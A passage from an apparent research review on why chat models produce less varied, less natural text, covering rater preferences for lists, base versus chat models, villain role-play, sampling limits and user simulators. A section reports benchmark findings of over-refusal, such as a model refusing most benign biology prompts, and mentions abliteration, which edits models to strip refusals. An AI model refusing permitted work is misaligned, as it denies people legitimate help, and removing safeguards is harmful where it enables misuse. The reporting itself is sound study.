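These results may be compatible with those for Olmo 3. Karouzos and colleagues found that suppressing that model's reasoning recovered almost no useful variety, and they concluded that the loss was in the weights. A loss in the weights can still appear mainly after a particular cue, because the weights determine how a model responds to each kind of input. In post-training, example answers follow the markers for an assistant's turn, so those markers can become the cue, and they remain when the reasoning is removed.

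Suppose a model opens a story the same way 90% of the time when it is acting as an assistant and 30% of the time otherwise. If the chat template always triggers the assistant behavior and a request without the template triggers it half the time, the same weights will produce that opening in 90% of templated stories and 60% of the others.

This would also explain why training without markers did little for short stories, since a plain request can trigger the assistant habit in a model that learned it from plain requests.

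### Raters' taste for lists, bold type and length

A chat template surrounds the input, but Suresh and colleagues wrote about constraints on responses. Chat models do tend strongly toward certain layouts, and human ratings help explain why.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, looked at about 50,000 pairs of answers that users had compared on Chatbot Arena. The preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. Users also favored bold type, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. GPT-4 usually showed the same preferences more strongly, as well as a preference for emojis and links.

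To test each feature separately, the team removed it from 200 answers and asked models to choose between the original and edited versions. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold type 89.5% of the time, with a list 76% of the time and with an affirmative tone 89% of the time. An unbiased judge would have chosen each version about 50% of the time. A reward for affirmative answers could be one reason GPT-4 began so many turns with "absolutely" in the simulated telephone calls.

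In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found an even stronger preference for lists. They had a language model add structure to answers without changing the content, and the models they tested as judges preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time. In a sample of the human ratings used to train some of these judges, people chose the structured answer in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer had structure.

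A 65.5% preference for lists is enough to make them dominate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it implies a reward gap of ln(65.5/34.5), or 0.64. With β at 0.1, the formula for the optimum multiplies the odds of a list over plain prose by about 600. This assumes raters were responding to the list itself, but they may partly have liked better-organized content.

Zhang and colleagues showed that a small amount of data can bias a reward model towards lists. They trained a reward model on pairs from which they had removed every answer with a list, and it chose lists 51% of the time. Adding about 500 pairs that favored lists, 0.7% of the data, raised this to 77.5%. They also used DPO to train Llama 3 8B towards the preferences of several reward models. Llama 3 already used a lot of bold type and lists, and it used more of both after every run, even when the reward model's training data had contained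 neither. Methods that keep generating and scoring new answers during training, such as PPO, amplified the bias further.

These experiments mostly used open-weight models, so heavy use of lists isn't specific to closed ones. It may even have improved the rankings of open-weight models more. When Zhang and colleagues ranked eight systems with a reward model corrected for bold type and lists, the four based on Llama fell one to three places from the uncorrected ranking, while the four based on Claude or GPT-4 rose. Eight systems are too few for a firm conclusion, but we would expect the opposite result if only the closed models had been trained into rigid layouts.

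The rating studies also don't show that a preference for lists makes answers less varied in meaning. A model could present ten different ideas in ten lists with the same layout. Layout more plausibly explains unnatural conversation, since people rarely speak in bullet points.

### Base and chat versions of Llama 2

*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024), an early study that linked safety to lost variety, compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model. Each version invented 100 customers and, for each customer, wrote a review of a coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch.

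The customers generated by the base model came from many countries, ranged in age from under 10 to nearly 70, and covered all 16 Myers–Briggs personality types. Those generated by the chat model came from only three countries, were all between 28 and 35, and had six personality types. Nearly all of the chat model's customers were women, whereas about 80% of the base model's were men. The base model's reviews ranged from angry to delighted, but almost all of the chat model's received the most positive score possible.

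In a second test, both versions continued the words "Grace Hopper was" 200 times. The average similarity between continuations, based on the words they used, was 0.16 for the base model and 0.35 for the chat model. The chat model's answers formed four groups, including a short biography and a list of interesting facts. When Mohammadi added a false start, "She was not", the chat model soon returned to one of its usual accounts.

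The third test measured how evenly each version spread its probability over the five likeliest next tokens:

entropy = −sum over the five tokens of p × log₂ p.

The base model's entropy averaged 1.48 bits, roughly the same as choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. The chat model's averaged 0.96 bits, or roughly 1.9 tokens. Five equally likely tokens would give 2.32 bits.

Mohammadi blamed the loss on RLHF, which Meta had used partly to make the model safer. But the comparison can't show whether safety was responsible, because Meta combined scores from separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and the chat version had also gone through supervised fine-tuning. The chat version's uniformly positive coffee machine reviews could come from training against negative content or from raters who liked enthusiastic answers.

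The template probably contributed to the loss of variety in the customer test, where Mohammadi used it for the chat model. The other two tests didn't use the template, and the chat model was still less varied than its base model, so removing the template doesn't fully restore variety.

### Playing villains

Safety tuning should have the clearest effect on characters who behave badly. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 800 fictional characters divided equally into heroes, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. They told each model that it was an expert actor, then gave it a character's profile and a scene. A language model scored the result, deducting points for anything out of character and adding a small bonus for longer dialogues.

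Average scores were 3.21 for heroes, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop came between the flawed characters and the egoists, so selfish characters were already difficult to portray. In one scene from a fantasy novel, a manipulative queen tries to talk her way into a suspicious king's tower. The open-weight GLM 4.6 wrote a tense battle of wits, while Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match.

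The table shows the seven models that Yi and colleagues ran both with and without explicit reasoning, using the scores without it.

| Model | Access | Heroes | Villains | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 3.39 | 2.80 | 0.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 3.20 | 2.56 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-Max | Closed | 3.19 | 2.48 | 0.71 |
| Grok 4 Fast | Closed | 3.15 | 2.43 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Closed | 3.23 | 2.48 | 0.75 |
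| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open-weight | 3.32 | 2.71 | 0.61 |
| GLM 4.5 | Open-weight | 3.15 | 2.69 | 0.46 |

The closed models' scores fell by 0.68 on average and the open-weight models' by 0.54. In the full ranking for villains, open-weight models took the top three places and averaged 2.69, compared with 2.57 for closed ones. This supports the narrower claim that closed models are somewhat worse at playing unpleasant people, which would matter to a developer who needs a simulated customer to lie about a refund. But the difference between the groups is small compared with the drop in both, and the open-weight DeepSeek V3 ranked second to last.

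Yi and colleagues attribute the drop to safety training, but they didn't vary the safety training of any model. Villains may be harder to write, and they made up only 2.6% of the collection that supplied the characters. Models could also write weak villains because they learned to be agreeable in general from ratings of helpfulness.

Loyal characters lost more points than cruel or manipulative ones. The average penalty was 3.43 for loyal heroes and 3.74 for loyal villains, compared with 3.33 for cruel villains and 3.39 for manipulative ones. Safety tuning doesn't teach models to avoid loyalty, so at least part of the difficulty must have another cause.

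### Whether closed models refuse more

If closed models have had more safety tuning, they should refuse more requests, including harmless ones. Some of them do in biology. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97% of its biological research prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 81%. Opus refused 92% of the prompts that the benchmark classed as benign. The open-weight Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1 refused less than 1%.

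Amazon's Nova Pro is also closed, but it too refused less than 1% of the prompts. It refused 87% when the same prompts were framed differently. A company's policy on biology therefore seems to matter more than whether it publishes its weights, and testing a single wording can give a misleading picture of a model.

*BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models on whether they refused dangerous biology questions and answered acceptable ones. No open-weight model came near the best closed ones at refusing. The best open-weight model, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B, met the benchmark's standard for refusals 47% of the time. But several closed models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and the GPT-4 generation, scored in the same range as the open-weight models.

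Biology is a special case because companies fear that a model could help someone make a weapon. On ordinary sensitive topics, open-weight models can refuse more than closed ones. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Veto*, asked 26 models survey questions about life and values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. They measured how much more often each model refused sensitive questions, such as those on religious tolerance, than benign ones. The difference was close to zero for the closed GPT-5 and 37.6 percentage points for ALLaM-7B, an open-weight model specialized in Arabic. Among models of known size, larger ones were not significantly more or less likely to refuse.

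Older results also give little support to a simple divide between closed and open-weight models. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that safety tuning raised the share of safe prompts that a small open-weight model refused from 2.8% to 16%. The higher rate was about the same as GPT-4's and well below that of the open-weight Llama 2 70B chat model.

Refusals can also hide variety that the model still has. Zahraei and colleagues examined the probabilities that models gave to the possible answers when they refused a sensitive question. These probabilities matched real survey results slightly better than the answers that models gave freely (0.718 against 0.690, where 1 is a perfect match). In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, refusals of sensitive questions rose from 9% after supervised fine-tuning to 19% after DPO and 36% after reinforcement learning, while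 the accuracy of the answers it gave hardly changed after DPO. Those stages trained many things at once, so we can't attribute the increase to safety data alone.

A high refusal rate is weak evidence of how a model writes in ordinary conversation. A model could refuse every question about viruses and still write varied dialogues about pets. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that safety tuning mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply to a harmful request, such as "I cannot". Refusal was also only a minor factor in the one-sided training experiments by Dierking and colleagues.

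### An experiment that would isolate safety tuning

No study appears to have removed safety tuning from an otherwise identical chat model and measured how varied or natural its everyday conversation was. *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) comes closest. It varied the amount of safety data and concluded that about 13,000 well-chosen examples could replace 60,000, with less harm to general performance and "output diversity". This is a useful hint, but the conclusion gives no figure for diversity. *Safety Tax* (2025) added safety tuning as a separate stage and found that training on blunt refusals seriously reduced reasoning ability, which is a different loss from reduced variety or naturalness.

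Some developers edit chat models to remove their refusals, a procedure called abliteration. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) found that this also changed decisions unrelated to refusing. In the two model families tested, the edited models became more optimistic, while their expressed confidence rose in one family and fell in the other. The original models had not refused any of the 10,800 decisions in the test, so the editing itself must have caused these changes. If an abliterated model wrote more varied text than the original, that therefore wouldn't prove that safety tuning had reduced the original's variety.

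A better test would start from one base model with published post-training data, such as Olmo 3, and train four copies.

| | Usual formatting | Conversational formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Safety data included | A | B |
| Safety data replaced with harmless examples | C | D |

The replacement examples should match the originals in number and length, because less training could also leave a model more varied. For the conversational copies, researchers would rewrite lists and headings as conversational prose and use the same style in the preference pairs. Each copy would write many answers to the same harmless prompts, with and without its template, and play both heroes and villains. People would judge the conversations without knowing which copy produced them.

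If D(A) is the variety of copy A's answers, the effect of removing safety data is

[(D(C) − D(A)) + (D(D) − D(B))] / 2,

and the effect of changing the formatting is

[(D(B) − D(A)) + (D(D) − D(C))] / 2.

If safety tuning narrows ordinary conversation, the first number should be clearly above zero on harmless prompts. If it only makes unpleasant roles harder, copies C and D should improve at playing villains but not heroes. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

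Models can be trained for helpfulness and harmlessness separately. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) did this and then combined the models, which led to fewer unnecessary refusals than standard RLHF. OpenAI has already made a suitable comparison model for GPT-4o, a "helpful-only" version that *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used to study harmful behavior. OpenAI filtered safety-related requests and refusals out of its training data, then rewarded it for answering every query. If OpenAI ran this version through the *DiaSynth* pipeline and it scored no better than the ordinary GPT-4o, safety tuning could not explain why Llama 3 came out ahead.

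## What access to a model's weights makes possible

Anyone with enough hardware could train the four copies of Olmo 3, but only OpenAI can run its helpful-only GPT-4o. This suggests a weaker version of the claim in *DiaSynth*. An open-weight chat model may be no more varied than a closed one when first downloaded, but developers can make it more varied.

### Going back to the base model

Google publishes base (pre-trained) versions of its Gemma 4 models alongside the chat versions, and Ai2 does the same for Olmo 3. An open-weight release doesn't have to include the base model, so developers have to check each release. Companies with closed models usually sell only the chat version. Anthropic launched five Claude models between 22 September and 9 November 2026, and its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) mention no base version of any of them.

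A base model keeps more variety, but it isn't much good at conversation without further training. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, measured how well models predict what people type to chatbots. They used perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p(token)).

A perplexity of 20 means that predicting the next token is as hard for the model as picking among 20 equally likely ones. Given a summary of what each user wanted, the base version of Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 48.1 on the users' real messages to ChatGPT, and the chat version did better, at 21.4.

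The base model's advantage appeared after fine-tuning. Naous and colleagues fine-tuned both versions to write users' messages, then tested them on conversations from PRISM, which they hadn't used for training. The model that started from the base version had a perplexity of 7.4, and the one that started from the chat version had a perplexity of 27.3 (lower is better). The researchers suspect that assistant training moves a model away from the way users write.

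### Sampling controls

A developer who runs an open-weight model can choose any temperature, use any rule for discarding tokens and ban particular words. They can also leave out the chat template, which made short stories much more varied in experiments by Yun and colleagues. Closed interfaces offer fewer controls, and some makers have been removing them.

In 2025, Anthropic let developers set either temperature or top-p on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not both. For its current flagship, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k (which keeps only the k most probable tokens), and some values return an error. Developers also can't prefill the model's answer, which means writing its first words themselves, for example to avoid a stock opening. Claude Haiku 5.5 can return the same errors. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6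 still accepts the sampling settings, though Anthropic says the resulting text might not carry its watermark.

Whether OpenAI lets users change a model's sampling settings depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. According to users' tests in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, but GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning effort is set to "none". In another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user tried to set GPT-5 nano's temperature to 0.1 and got an error message that the model supports only the default of 1. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow the "none" setting, while GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do. If the same pattern holds for these models, users can change the temperature only on the last three, with reasoning effort set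 to "none".

Google may be more permissive. TanStack's *Moving Sampling Options into modelOptions*, a guide to a software library, includes an example that sets both temperature and top-p for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The example comes from a third party and uses a model older than Gemini 4, so it's weak evidence of Google's current policy.

These limits matter less than they seem to, because changing the sampling settings restores little variety once training has narrowed a model's output. In the earlier example with β at 0.1, training made one answer 148 times as likely as another that had been equally likely before. If the choice between them depends on a single token, doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 reduces the ratio to the square root of 148, or about 12. The rarer answer then appears 8% of the time instead of 0.7%. But the higher temperature also affects every other token, including those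 where only one word makes sense, so the text may become incoherent before the two answers are close to equally likely.

Sampling more answers doesn't add much variety either. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) reports that the open-weight Qwen3-8B named only about 18 different shades in 100 attempts at "Name a shade of blue". When asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books, it named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times.

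### Training a model to play the user

Post-training teaches a chat model to write the assistant's side of a conversation, and Naous and colleagues used similar data to teach a model to write the user's side. They took 384,336 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and had GPT-4o summarize each user's goal without the details. They then fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3 8B on about 344,000 of these conversations. The model learned to write the user's next message from the summary and the conversation so far, and to produce a special marker when the user had stopped replying.

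They compared the result, UserLM-8b, with chat models prompted to play a user. The prompts told these models to spread their requests over several messages, keep them short and make occasional typing errors.

| Measure | Llama 3 8B chat, prompted | GPT-4o, prompted | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording in first messages | 81.31 | 74.42 | 94.55 | 94.01 |
| Words copied from the summary of the goal (%) | 23.95 | 7.68 | 2.69 | 1.68 |
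| Ending the conversation when the person did (maximum 100) | 3.51 | 1.38 | 63.54 | – |
| Detector's confidence that a person wrote the text (%) | 0.20 | 3.31 | 80.21 | 90.15 |

The open-weight Llama chat model sounded no more human than the closed GPT-4o. Naous and colleagues got more human-sounding text from UserLM-8b, which they made by training Llama's base version on what people had written. The detector, Pangram, mostly detects the style of AI assistants, so the last row partly shows that UserLM-8b doesn't sound like an assistant, which isn't quite the same as sounding like a person.

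GPT-4o solved 74.6% of a set of maths and coding tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. They may be right, but they had no real users attempt the same tasks. UserLM-8b also often added demands, such as a ban on certain Python functions, so some of the drop could come from UserLM-8b making the tasks harder than a person would.

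Training UserLM-8b took 227 hours on four graphics processors (GPUs), which a university group can afford. The model lacks the chat version's safety tuning, however, and Naous and colleagues warn that it may be more likely to produce toxic language.

### Simulated and real users in 2026

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026; not the EAD team) compared conversations by user simulators with about 1,000 real ones on 16 subjects, from nutrition to job applications. Each simulator received the same task as the real user and talked to GPT-4o mini. The prompted models in the table had only a generic instruction to act as a human user.

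| Who wrote the user's messages | Words per conversation | Richness of vocabulary | Difference from people in feedback (0 = none) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 150 | 59.0 | – |
| UserLM-8b | 90 | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 3, prompted (open-weight) | 309 | 112.6 | 27.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted (closed) | 418 | 112.4 | 45.4 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted (closed) | 659 | 153.4 | 27.5 |

The feedback column compares how often simulated and real users gave feedback such as praise, complaints and requests for another attempt. Prompted models gave far more praise than real users did, and the open-weight Gemma 3 had much the same faults as the closed models. All three also used a much richer vocabulary than real users. A developer who chose a simulator by its vocabulary score would pick GPT-5.2, even though it wrote more than four times as much as a real user.

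UserLM-8b was closest to people on most measures, but its vocabulary was too limited and the test setup gave it some advantage. Part of the test data came from WildChat, the collection Naous and colleagues had used to train it. Liu and colleagues also followed the developers' advice to reject any message shorter than 3 words or longer than 25, which partly explains why its conversations were so short.

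UserLM-8b did much worse on customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 models play customers in 165 airline and shop tasks. They scored each model from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched people in its behavior, the service agent's success rate and its ratings of the agent. People scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest to them with 76.0, followed by the closed Gemini 2.0 Flash with 74.7. GPT-4o scored 71.2 and UserLM-8b 62.0. Three other models fine-tuned to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

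The tasks probably explain much of this reversal. The τ-bench tasks used here give the customer detailed instructions, such as which flight to change and what to accept instead. UserLM-8b had learned from vague summaries of what ChatGPT users wanted. It packed nearly twice as many order numbers and similar details into each message as people did, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues blame the fine-tuned models' limited ability to follow complex role-playing instructions. Fine-tuning on human conversations seems to help most when they resemble the ones the developer wants to simulate.

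GPT-4o failed in a different way. 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and only 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's.

A simulator that resembles people isn't necessarily more useful. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested usefulness directly in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a small assistant by reinforcement learning, each against a different simulated user. All the main simulators came from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model. Some role-played from a prompt, and one was fine-tuned on WildChat users. They then had 283 people compare the assistants.

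The assistant trained against the basic role-playing simulator won 51% of comparisons with the untrained one, about the same as chance, while the assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulator won 58%. The gap was wider on WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users.

| Simulator used in training | Win rate against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|
| Role-play from a prompt | 55.4% |
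| Role-play, starting with a real user's first message | 59.9% |
| Role-play with varied personas | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on human messages | 68.4% |

Personas closed a little under half of the gap between basic role-play and fine-tuning. When Suh and colleagues switched to a 32-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose to 75.0% with the fine-tuned simulator but only to 63.3% with role-play and personas. This is better evidence than a similarity score because only the simulated user changed in the main comparison and real people judged the outcome. But the study didn't include a leading closed model as a role-player, so it can't show that a small fine-tuned simulator would beat one.

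Fine-tuning can also cost much less than training UserLM-8b did. Skobelev and colleagues brought four small models close to human variety on opinion surveys using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Finding enough human text of the right kind may be harder than the training itself.

### Rewarding variety during training

A developer without human data can change what the training rewards. *Forty Shades of Blue* introduces a method called MoDA, which trains one model to give different answers when it is assigned different numbered roles. It works as follows:

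1. For each of 10,000 training prompts, the original model writes five answers. A reward model scores them, and the scores set a minimum standard for that prompt: lowest score + α × (highest score − average score), where α is a setting.
2. The model in training answers the same prompt six times. Each time, the system prompt assigns it a different role, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6", with no description of what the role means.
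3. The reward model scores the six answers. Better answers earn more, up to a limit.
4. An answer that meets the minimum standard also earns a reward for variety. This is its distance from the most similar of the other five answers, (1 − cosine similarity) / 2.
5. The program subtracts penalties for excessive length, switching languages and faulty formatting.
6. Training makes answers with above-average rewards for their group more likely and the others less likely.

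Comparing each answer only with the one most similar to it in step 4 prevents one unusual answer from making the whole group look varied. Suppose five roles give the scarecrow joke and the sixth gives an unrelated one. Each of the five matches another answer exactly, so its reward for variety is 0, while the sixth gets 0.5. If the reward were the average distance to the other five answers, each repeated joke would get 0.1.

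The minimum standard stops the model from earning rewards for nonsense. When the developers rewarded variety alone, the model gave the most varied answers of any version tested, but its accuracy collapsed when it used its roles. Assigning numbered roles to the original model without any training produced less varied answers than MoDA, whose mean embedding distance was 77% higher.

The next table shows the results for Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched off. Variety is the mean embedding distance, and quality is each benchmark's own score.

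| Task | Variety before | Variety after | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench | 0.224 | 0.470 | 4.58 | 5.47 |
| Scientific hypotheses | 0.144 | 0.547 | 4.03 | 3.80 |
| Ideas for research papers | 0.155 | 0.176 | 4.25 | 3.96 |

Variety rose sharply on two of the three tasks and hardly at all on the third. Quality fell slightly on both scientific tasks. With reasoning on, variety on NoveltyBench rose even more, from 0.258 to 0.800, but quality dropped from 4.90 to 3.39. A developer can leave out the role to get the model's ordinary single answer. Without the role and with reasoning off, average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%.

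Some of the accuracy gains are suspiciously large. The open-weight GLM-4-9B went from 22% to 85% on school maths problems, which probably means some of the original model's answers were marked wrong because of how they were presented.

The trained Qwen model gave 40 different shades of blue in 100 attempts. When asked for a book that often appears on top lists, it gave a different title in each of its six roles, but four of the titles contained the word "night". One of these was *The Night Fire*, a Michael Connelly crime novel and a doubtful answer. So the model can still repeat itself in ways that counting different answers doesn't detect.

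Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, changed preference tuning instead. Their version of DPO weights each training pair by how diverse, novel, surprising and good the preferred answer is, so unusual good answers have more influence. They trained small Llama and Mistral models on human answers to creativity tests, and these models produced more novel and diverse answers than GPT-4o. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture*, report that a Llama 3.1 model from this project gave 7.35 distinct answers out of 10 on NoveltyBench, compared with 5.24 for the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. The model's label suggests that it may have had only the project's supervised fine-tuning, in which case the gain came from imitating human answers rather than from the new version of DPO.

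### What users of closed models can do instead

Prompting gives users of closed models part of the same benefit. Verbalized Sampling and keeping earlier answers in the conversation both work on these models. Tu and colleagues offer a more elaborate method called PRISM, which is unrelated to the collection of conversations with the same name. It searches the web for three random nouns, extracts ideas from the results, links them to the user's request and gives the model this network of ideas before it answers.

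With this method, GPT-4o mini's score on NoveltyBench rose from 2.65 distinct answers to 3.41, which is still well below the score of the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. Every answer also needs several searches and extra calls to a model, and the random material could make a simulated customer go off topic.

Personas are cheaper but less predictable. They helped in Suh and colleagues' experiment. But when Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a persona based on their own findings about real customers, its overall score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6, even though some of its habits moved closer to people's. In Liu and colleagues' study, a persona written for each task made GPT-5.2 more long-winded, at 2,102 words per conversation.

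Hosted fine-tuning, in which the maker trains a private copy of its model on a customer's data, is the closest substitute for having the weights. Dierking and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning and DPO on OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 mini, so a developer could in principle train such a model on human conversations. The maker still decides which models and methods to offer. Customers normally have to start from the chat version, which Naous and colleagues found to be the worse starting point. They also can't run a method like MoDA unless the service lets them define their own rewards.

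A closed model may still be the practical choice for a single batch of data. GPT-4o's dialogues in *DiaSynth* averaged about 240 tokens, so 10,000 dialogues of that length would contain about 2.4 million tokens. At Anthropic's price of $40 per million output tokens, Claude Fable 5.2 would write them for about $100, not counting prompts and reasoning. Training and checking a custom model takes far more work, so it makes sense mainly for a developer who will use the model repeatedly.

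Access to the weights also helps less as models grow, because few outside groups could afford to retrain a model with a trillion parameters. The custom models in these studies had at most 32 billion. However, developers can use different models for different parts of a task. In the tests by Naous and colleagues, the small open-weight UserLM-8b wrote the user's messages and the closed GPT-4o wrote the assistant's replies, so only UserLM-8b needed special training.
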